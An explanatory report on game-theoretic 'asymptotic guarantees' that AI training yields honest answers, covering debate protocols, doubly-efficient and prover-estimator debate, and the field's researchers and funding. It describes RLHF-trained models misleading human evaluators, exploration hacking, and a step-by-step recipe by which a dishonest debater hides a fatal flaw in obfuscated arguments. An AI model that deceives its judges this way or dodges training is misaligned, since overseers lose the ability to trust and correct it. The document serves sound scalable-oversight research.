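# Asymptotic guarantees for AI safety: using game theory to prove that a training equilibrium yields honest answers

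## What is an asymptotic guarantee of honesty?

In AI safety, an asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if the process has enough training time, a large enough model, and good enough data from humans. Most of this work aims at honesty, and its main tool is game theory. Researchers design a game for AI systems to play during training, then try to prove that any system that plays it nearly as well as possible must also answer almost every question correctly. The best-developed game is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge decides who won, and the verdict sets both systems' rewards.

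This work was motivated by the problem that training rewards the answers a judge approves, which may not be true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. On easy questions, the answers people approve are mostly true. On hard questions, the judge often cannot tell whether an answer is true, and then a convincing wrong answer is rated as highly as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this problem on ordinary tasks. Training raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators made more mistakes when judging the models' answers after training than before, and on question answering they marked more wrong answers as right with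 full confidence. Models trained on a reward without the same flaws misled people far less often, which suggests that those flaws were the cause.

A patient person could still check the work of those models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses systems that outperform their judges, where a human may not be able to assess either the answer or the system's justification for it. Researchers call the task of rewarding such systems accurately "scalable oversight".

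### The form of the proof

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a proof would have to show. A designer writes a protocol, which consists of the rules of an exchange and a formula for calculating rewards from the finished exchange. Together these define a game. The protocol succeeds if, at every equilibrium of that game, the answering system correctly answers almost all questions from a given distribution.

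In each round, the trainer draws a question at random. The first system, Alice, answers yes or no, then exchanges messages with the second system, Bob. A verifier, which is a procedure that uses little compute and can consult human judgement, converts the messages into a number between −1 and 1. Alice receives that number as a reward and Bob receives its negative.

The error rate is the share of questions Alice still gets wrong, and the proofs bound it in terms of a small number ε. For their own protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice is right with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium, if the questions break down into smaller claims in a suitably robust way. A smaller ε requires the two players to be closer to an exact equilibrium.

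### Equilibria in one small table

A toy version of the game illustrates the vocabulary. Alice gives a right or wrong answer, and Bob either checks it or accepts it. The numbers are Alice's payoffs.

| | Bob checks | Bob accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the right answer** | 1 | 1 |
| **Alice gives a wrong answer** | −2 | 2 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If Bob accepts everything, Alice's best response is a wrong answer, which gives her a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If Alice answers wrongly, Bob's best response is to check.

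A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here Alice always answers correctly and Bob checks at least a quarter of the time, which is often enough that Alice gains nothing by answering wrongly. Bob's exact rate can vary, so the game has many equilibria, but Alice is truthful in all of them. This matters because if a game had one truthful equilibrium and one false one, we would learn little about where training ends up by proving that the truthful one exists.

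Real training will at best come close to an equilibrium, but we can also use the table to limit the error rate in that case. Suppose Alice answers wrongly a fraction *s* of the time and Bob checks a fraction *q* of the time. Bob could gain 4*s*(1 − *q*) by always checking, and Alice could gain *s*(4*q* − 1) by always answering correctly. These gains add up to 3*s*, whatever *q* is. If neither player can gain more than α, then 3*s* is at most 2α, so Alice is wrong at most 2α/3 of the time. With α at 0.03, that is 2% of answers. The theorems about debate are much harder to prove, but they also limit how often answers are wrong when the players are close to an equilibrium.

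In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and gives the best reply. If Alice leads, committing to wrong answers makes Bob check and gives Alice a payoff of −2, so Alice commits to right answers. This result depends on Bob finding the best reply, which is trivial when the game has only two columns. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a real debate, Bob's winning reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this weaker kind of equilibrium because they build Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against a copy of Alice, which they can do only once Alice is fixed.

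A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. Right answers are not dominant in the table, because a wrong answer gives Alice a higher payoff whenever Bob accepts. If the 2 in the bottom corner were 0, as if the judge caught some wrong answers unaided, right answers would be dominant, because Alice would do better with the truth in both columns. Li and colleagues hold that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, because a learner with a dominant strategy is pushed towards it even when its opponent is only half-trained.

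Small, sensible-looking changes to the rewards can also lead to wrong answers at equilibrium. Suppose the designer wants to discourage frivolous objections and fines Bob for checking an answer that turns out to be right, so that the top left entry becomes 2. Bob now prefers to accept right answers, but if he accepts, Alice prefers to give wrong ones. In the only equilibrium left, Alice answers wrongly 20% of the time, up from zero without the fine.

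### What counts as a strategy, and who the judge is

In the real games, a strategy is a whole trained model. Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium over model weights or policies, not over the moves two debaters make within a single argument. A policy is everything a model would do in every debate it might enter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest thinking of the strategy sets as all the language models of a given architecture and size. The table for a real game therefore has a row for every possible setting of a very large network's weights.

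Equilibrium then means that neither debater could raise its expected payoff by changing its policy. Because expected payoffs average over all the questions in the distribution, an average-case theorem allows a policy to be close to equilibrium while getting some rare kind of question wrong every time. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result, for a new protocol, that honesty is the best policy on each individual question.

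The proofs model human judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, an oracle is a black box that answers any query in one step. The debaters and the verifier can use the oracle only by asking it yes-or-no questions. Each query represents human labour, so a good protocol solves a huge problem with few queries.

Treating human judgement as an oracle is a large simplification. The oracle is a fixed function, whereas a person gets tired and may answer differently depending on who is asking. More seriously, the proofs define the correct answer to a big question through the oracle's answers to small ones. If human judgement is wrong about the small questions, a system can satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about the world. Li and colleagues say that all earlier theory of debate makes the same assumption. They also prove that no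 protocol using human judgement only in this way can do better than theirs on the class of problems they study.

### Why settle for this kind of proof?

This report uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" as the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, defined it in May 2025. It means a proof that a process with "enough resources", such as high-quality human data, training time and neural network capacity, will meet some specification. The team chose to pursue such proofs because it thought that experiments on present models may be too weak as evidence about future ones, and that full formal verification, a mathematical proof about the finished system, may be too hard.

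Many people who want guarantees of any kind object to relying on tests. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), observes that a test covers a finite list of prompts. A failure proves that there is a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users also wrap models in software that calls them repeatedly in ways the testers did not foresee. Dalrymple proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a verified proof that the risk stays below a set bound. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system acts on, and a specification of harm within that model. Someone could conceivably write these for an electricity grid, but it is hard to know where to begin for an AI that gives research advice, because its effects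 depend on the decisions of the people who read its advice.

An asymptotic guarantee needs no model of the outside world and no inspection of the finished network, because it is a claim about what the training rewards. Buhl and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this kind of reasoning an "incentives" argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists arguments about training incentives among the possible ingredients of a future safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The argument there is empirical, in that evidence that a training process does not encourage unwanted goals increases confidence in the resulting model. The report adds that this might not make a complete safety case by itself. UK AISI's team agrees, and wants proofs alongside tests of behaviour and studies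 of model internals.

The word "guarantee" overstates what anyone expects to achieve. Resolution, a nonprofit that several of the programme's authors founded in 2026, says that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It intends to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can, but it does not intend to prove them for neural networks. The existing debate theorems follow this pattern. They prove results about the equilibrium and assume that more training brings a model to it, so the "asymptotic" part of the name is so far mostly a hope.

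### Honest or correct?

UK AISI's team gives several reasons for starting with honesty. A deceptive system can hide the facts its overseers need, and many of the ways a misaligned AI could do great damage involve deception. An honest system also helps against other dangers, since people can ask it whether a proposed action would cause harm and use it for further safety research with less fear of sabotage. Finally, honesty is easier to define precisely than most things people might want from an AI, and in some domains people can check it.

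Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", and the theorems bound how often Alice's answer matches the true one. In ordinary speech, honesty means saying what one believes. The formal definition instead counts a sincere but mistaken model as dishonest and a model that states a truth it does not believe as honest. Even UK AISI's team uses the ordinary meaning when it warns that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong", which the formal definition rules out.

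Still, it makes sense to define honesty by a model's answers, because a reward can depend on an answer and nobody yet has a dependable way to read a model's beliefs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' positive results also cover only problems where some available model can correctly answer every smaller question that the big one breaks into, so that the AI, as they put it, "in some sense" knows the answer. On those problems, a wrong answer looks much more like a lie than like ignorance. On other problems, the proofs do not guarantee that training will produce a correct answer.

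Good behaviour also requires more than correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers a debater that argues honestly and within the rules but still discloses information through the transcript that it should withhold.

A theorem of this kind supports a claim about a real system only if four conditions hold. Training must reach the equilibrium or come close to it. The model must not avoid well-rewarded behaviour in order to stop training from reinforcing it, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. The judge must decide the small questions well enough, without errors that all lean the same way. The remaining errors must be tolerable where people use the system, even if the system can choose which questions it gets wrong. Buhl and colleagues organised their debate safety case around similar conditions, and wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong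 argument of this sort.

### Who works on it

The field is small, and many of its researchers have recently changed employers. Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI and now holds the same post at Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came with him from AISI's Alignment Team, and the other founders came from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, are at Google DeepMind. Lijie Chen is at UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin.

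Resolution has by far the largest single sum, a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that is its only backer for now. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. It covers a wide range of alignment research, including debate theory.

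Public money has come mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of self-interested agents. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contribute, so companies that build AI systems are funding some of the theory about them. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer, but that plan seems to have lapsed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes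 a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to make other academic grants.

Some people in AI safety doubt that the programme can succeed in time. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, at a conference on alignment theory. In the version gustaf published that November (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement when asked to show his view by raising his hand.

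## How can a debate make honesty win before a judge who cannot check the answer, and when does it fail?

In the toy game above, the payoffs assumed that Bob could expose a wrong answer from Alice by checking it. When the question is hard, the judge cannot tell whether an answer is wrong, even if Bob says it is. Debate gets around this by having the two systems narrow their disagreement step by step until it is small enough for the judge to settle.

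*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original rules. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the first answer and skip the debate.

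Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, because switching concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, although the full case for any destination is a huge tree of points and replies.

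If both debaters are strong, the judge needs to see only one line of argument. Bob picks the objections most likely to defeat Alice's answer, so if her answer survives those, it would probably have survived the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell which opening move is best but can watch two experts play on from a given move and count the score at the end.

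All this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, it could adapt to the pixels already revealed, and the honest debater's win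 rate in four-pixel games fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested strong play, not whether training would produce it.

### Why alternating moves are so powerful

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, to find out how hard a question debate can settle. H's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

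On its own, H can answer only the questions it can compute, which form the class P. If Alice may show H a string x that supports her answer, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", and these questions form the class NP. Sudoku is an example, since a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

Now let Bob reply with a string y. Alice wins if she has an x that survives every possible y, so the question becomes "does there exist an x such that, for all y, H accepts?" Normally we would have to try every y to answer that. Here we only need the one that Bob picks, because Bob wants to refute Alice and has the computing power to find a refutation if there is one. His single reply stands in for all of them. Every further pair of moves adds another "there exists" (∃) and another "for all" (∀):

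∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question q, statements of this form cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The debate theorem follows directly from this textbook result. It states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a deterministic process for exponentially many steps. Debate in this form cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the result of optimal play by trying every possible transcript, which takes a very long time but only a polynomial amount of memory.

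Counting primes shows how the zooming works. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half. If she gives the true figure of 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob, who can count the primes himself, picks the upper half, and Alice must split it again. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. Perhaps Alice says that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and test one. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate needs only n splits, while a direct count would have to test 2ⁿ candidates.

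A 1992 theorem shows that a single strong system can also convince a weak judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But that theorem covers only computations that someone can write down as exact mathematics, and nobody can write down human judgement that way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate theorem still holds if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person, while the single-prover theorem does not. Adding a second debater is therefore one way to handle computations that depend on human judgement.

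### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the "debate query complexity" of a problem, or DQC, as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. Their main theorem is:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here f is a yes-or-no function of an n-bit input, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the computer also use a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input length. So if debate can solve a problem efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads only O(log n) bits, and debate with such a judge cannot solve any problem outside PSPACE/poly.

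In the proof, the debaters take over most of the judge's work. At the end of an ordinary debate, the judge would check the transcript using a procedure that we can picture as a circuit of m simple logic gates. Here, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he claims does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log m bits, and three more bits for its claimed output and two inputs. If Alice has been honest, every gate is right and Bob's accusation fails. If she has lied about the final output, at least one gate must be wrong, and Bob can point to it.

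Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and roughly the minimum for any function that depends on every bit of its input. Their proof gives a somewhat higher bound, the logarithm of the checking circuit's size plus 3, which is at most 43 queries for a circuit with n² gates, where n is the number of input bits. These counts leave out the length of the transcript, which the debaters still have to write, and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Whether so few queries are enough when that power is limited is an open problem.

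### What happened when people debated

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran with human experts at OpenAI in 2019. The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics puzzles. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one, before a judge who did not know the physics. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

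Free-form debates failed because dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team therefore imposed rounds that each narrowed the debate to one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters could then exploit ambiguity. For example, "the displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together, and a dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked. The uncommitted liar had the same advantage in the digits experiment.

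The team's remedy was cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant. A liar must then either settle on one meaning in advance, which lets the honest debater point directly to the flaw, or risk giving contradictory answers. This is easy to do with a language model, by querying the same model with the later messages removed. For people, the team suggested approximations such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

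In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In an ordinary debate, any object the debaters argue about has to fit in the transcript. With cross-examination, Alice can commit to an exponentially long object without writing it down. Bob can ask fresh copies of her about any bit of it, and since the copies cannot coordinate, she can stay consistent only by answering from one fixed object. If that object contains an error, Bob points to it, and the judge checks only the few bits involved.

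### A flaw that nobody can find

All these results rely on Bob finding the flaw in every false argument. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and said they had no fix. Irving and others had raised the general worry years before, but Barnes and Christiano found that people could readily produce such arguments in ordinary language, and that the arguments looked much like honest ones.

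For example, suppose x is the product of two very large random primes, and the question is whether x is prime. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows with near certainty that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. In the version in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, she divides the numbers below x into q intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor of x other than 1. If all q claims were true, x would be prime, so Bob cannot object to her logic. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that at least one claim is false. But Bob has to say which one, and that is as hard as factoring x. If he could reliably pick the right interval, he could do so again each time Alice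 split the chosen interval into q smaller ones, and he would factor x within a modest number of rounds.

Bob can only guess. The debate narrows to a single number, and Alice's last claim is that this number does not divide x. Unless Bob has made the very unlikely guess that leads to one of x's two prime factors, her claim is true, so the judge checks it and she wins.

The proof fails at its "for all" step. In the 2018 theorem, one reply from Bob could stand in for every possible reply because Bob always found the one that refuted Alice. In this example, that reply still exists and names an interval that contains a factor, but Bob has no feasible way to compute it. The theorem still holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, but nobody can train those, and Alice can win with a lie against any opponent that somebody could train. In the toy table, this is equivalent to removing the column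 in which Bob checks.

Even the prime-counting debate fails for the same reason once the numbers are large. Barnes and colleagues had already worked through a general case of this kind in *Writeup*. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over long ones. Alice overstates the total by k, estimates the two halves, and spreads her excess evenly between them, so that neither half looks wrong. Bob picks a half at random, which contains only about half of the excess, and the excess halves again with every further split. If there are many more splits than log₂ k, by the time the range is short enough to count exactly, Alice's figure for it is probably correct.

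If the judge sided with Bob whenever neither debater could find a flaw, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, correct argument by insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. A correct argument and an obfuscated one look nearly identical to the judge, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right. The judge can reliably tell them apart only by inspecting so many steps that a flaw would have turned up.

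Barnes and Christiano doubted that the primality example would cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in a short proof is easy to find but a factor of x is not. They were more worried about their physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps at once. Two honest arguments they mapped had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

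They also give a general recipe for obfuscation, which is clearest in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but nobody can tell which. She defends each assertion in the same way with fresh unknown statements, which gives four assertions, still with exactly one false. After 20 rounds she has over a million assertions and only one is false, so any one that Bob picks is almost certainly true.

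Informally, the dishonest debater keeps choosing subclaims that sound like what an honest debater would say and that have about an even chance of being true if the main claim is false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had studied. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is hard to say how often the trick would work against new opponents. But the logical recipe does not depend on anyone's skill at physics, and training a model to win debates would reward it for discovering something similar.

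The practical loss is large. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those for which someone can write out a complete argument of polynomial length that a randomised procedure can check in polynomial time. Experts are often justifiably confident in things they could not prove to a layperson this way, because their confidence comes from long experience with similar cases. Debate was supposed to make that kind of knowledge usable by unpacking only the disputed parts. The optimality proof by Li and colleagues implies that some of this loss is unavoidable, because on problems that only all-or-nothing arguments can settle, the number of black-box queries needed to find the flaw grows with the size of the whole tree of subclaims.

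### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) repaired the proof by limiting how much work an honest debater may need to do. Its definition requires completeness, which means that if the answer is right, Alice can defend it in polynomial time against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. It also requires soundness, which means that if the answer is wrong, Bob can defeat it in polynomial time against any Alice, however powerful. The debate is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debaters and the judge must be able to do their part with little computation.

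In the basic protocol, everyone starts with an agreed set of instructions for answering the question. The instructions take T steps to carry out, and some steps consult human judgement. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on, and checks whether the step follows from them, asking a person if necessary.

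If Alice's answer is right, she can write a transcript with no wrong steps, and any step Bob points to will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the ones before it. Bob finds that step by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his results with hers. This takes him about as long as it takes an honest Alice, so he can find any flaw. The honest debaters need time O(T log T), and the judge needs time O(l log T), where l is the length of one query to a person. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

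This rules out the obfuscated primality argument. Alice can no longer say that x has no factor in any of q intervals and wait for Bob to guess. She would have to write out the check of every possible factor, which is far too long for the agreed transcript. The Miller-Rabin test does fit, and it gives the right answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the halving strategy of 2018 is safe under the same limit on the length of the computation. Alice states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. This works because Bob can run the whole computation, so he always knows which half to pick. Zooming in fails only when the argument is too large for either debater to work through.

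Human judgement also varies from person to person, so a second protocol has Alice state a probability at each step. Suppose she is reviewing whether caffeine helps students learn, and her instructions are to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. She leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

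Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires that if no single judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The judge then needs a number of samples proportional to K². The honest side wins at least three-fifths of the time, and repeating the debate raises that share. Google DeepMind researchers have checked this theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when the number of judgements is constant, it can be very large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw about 20 million samples to settle one objection, though a tighter analysis could probably reduce that a great deal.

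Doubly-efficient debate demands more of the debaters. They may invent the plan and the argument for it themselves, but someone has to be able to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, at a length the models can handle. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a piece of software. In the 2018 game it would explain only the function that its critic disputed, but in doubly-efficient debate it must document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The human still reads almost none of this, which saves a lot of work if an expert would otherwise have to read all of it. But debate can no longer handle the exponentially large arguments that made the PSPACE theorem attractive, and it cannot help when a model reaches a correct answer through reasoning that has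 no human-readable version of reasonable length.

If the models must write everything out anyway, one may be enough. Debate relies on two models of equal ability and on one of them having an incentive to tell the truth, and Chen and colleagues doubt that either is safe to assume. They show that a single model can convince the judge if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements change. The judge can then spot-check the computation, using a number of human judgements that grows roughly as 1/ε. This makes sense when the answer depends on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. If a single judgement could change the result, a spot-check would probably miss it, and the judge would need an opponent like Bob to point it out.

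Robustness also offers a way to restore zooming. If an argument can survive a few wrong subclaims, a liar must get many of them wrong to change the conclusion, which makes the errors easier to catch. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, relies on this to let debaters leave most of the argument unwritten.

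## How does prover-estimator debate stop obfuscation from paying?

In older protocols, Bob had to point to the flaw in Alice's argument, so he lost to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody could find. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice must then say which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can choose probabilities that reflect that uncertainty, and Alice can't identify one that is wrong.

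Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the protocol in June 2025. Their main theorem contained an error, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

### One debate, round by round

Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and both sides accept that it does if at least three of five trials found that it did. Four of the trials did. Each trial's finding is decided by a majority of five smaller points, and each of those points by a majority of five details that a person can check. For simplicity, assume that four of the five support the correct answer at every level.

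Alice opens by answering yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A trusted random-number generator draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, together with a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.
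3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He takes them in order, and each probability may depend on how the earlier subclaims came out.
4. The generator draws true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns the draws into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

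The verdict in step 4 comes entirely from Bob's own numbers, so it checks his consistency. If Alice said his earlier probability was too low, she receives the verdict minus that probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of this amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob receives the negative of her payoff. Averaged over the draws, Alice gains when Bob's new numbers contradict his old one in the direction she named, and loses when they contradict it in the other direction.

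In the last round, a human judge decides the one remaining detail, and that answer replaces the draw. If the detail is part of Alice's own evidence, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies it, as in cross-examination.

### Not knowing where the flaw is

In the primality example, Alice claims that each of five intervals contains no factor of x. Bob knows that x is not prime, so he starts with a probability near zero. Suppose exactly one interval contains a factor, and neither Alice nor Bob has any idea which.

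Bob gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true. His later probabilities can depend on the earlier draws, so he can also express that exactly one subclaim is false. For instance, if the first four come out true, he gives the fifth a probability of zero. All five subclaims must be true for x to be prime, so the verdict is always 0. This matches Bob's opening number, so Alice gets nothing from the consistency check.

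She now has to pick an interval. If she says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 one time in five, so her gain averages zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap, and the average is still zero. Splitting the interval again does not help her, because Bob can spread his uncertainty over the new pieces in the same way.

In the 2018 game, Alice won this debate because her last small claim was nearly always true. Here a true last claim earns her almost nothing, because Bob had already said it was probably true. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and very likely the programmer can't either.

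### Why the stakes grow

Bob's new freedom also gives him a way to cheat. Suppose Alice truthfully says the drug works, and Bob claims the probability of that is zero. He must then give probabilities for the five trials. If he gives honest ones, the vote will favour the drug and Alice will receive the full difference of 1.

He can do better by picking two of the four favourable trials at random and declaring both unfavourable. Only two trials then support the drug, so the vote fails every time and his numbers are consistent. Each favourable trial still has a 50% chance of being declared favourable, so his error is only 0.5 on any subclaim, compared with 1 on the main claim.

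Alice continues with one of those trials. Bob has said 50%, so half the time he declares two of the four supporting points false, and half the time he declares none false. He therefore gives each point a probability of 75%, an error of 0.25. After the third split the error is 0.125. The judge then checks the last detail, to which Bob gave 87.5%, and finds it true. If every round had the same stake, Alice would gain 0.125 for exposing a complete lie.

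So the stake has to grow as fast as the lie can shrink. In this example, the stake doubles each round, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so Alice's gain at the end is 0.125 × 8 = 1. If Bob instead gives honest numbers after the first split, Alice catches an error of 0.5 at a stake of 2 and still gains 1.

Mixed strategies do not help him either. Call Bob's error on the main claim e₃, and his largest errors after the first, second and third splits e₂, e₁ and e₀. An honest Alice always continues with the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. In this example, errors of at most e₂ on the subclaims can make the verdict wrong by at most 2e₂. Alice therefore gains at least e₃ − 2e₂ on average in the first round, and the whole debate gives her at least:

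(e₃ − 2e₂) + 2(e₂ − 2e₁) + 4(e₁ − 2e₀) + 8e₀ = e₃

The middle terms cancel, so if Alice loses reward in one round, she gets it back in a later one. Her opening reward adds 1 − e₃ on average, because that is how often the draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her true answer. Her total is at least 1, whatever Bob says and however much computing power he has.

### Stability

The doubling worked because the vote could magnify Bob's errors by at most a factor of 2. In general this factor is ρ, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's overall probability for every subclaim is within δ of the truth, his implied probability for the main claim is within ρδ of the truth. This must hold for any combination of errors within those limits.

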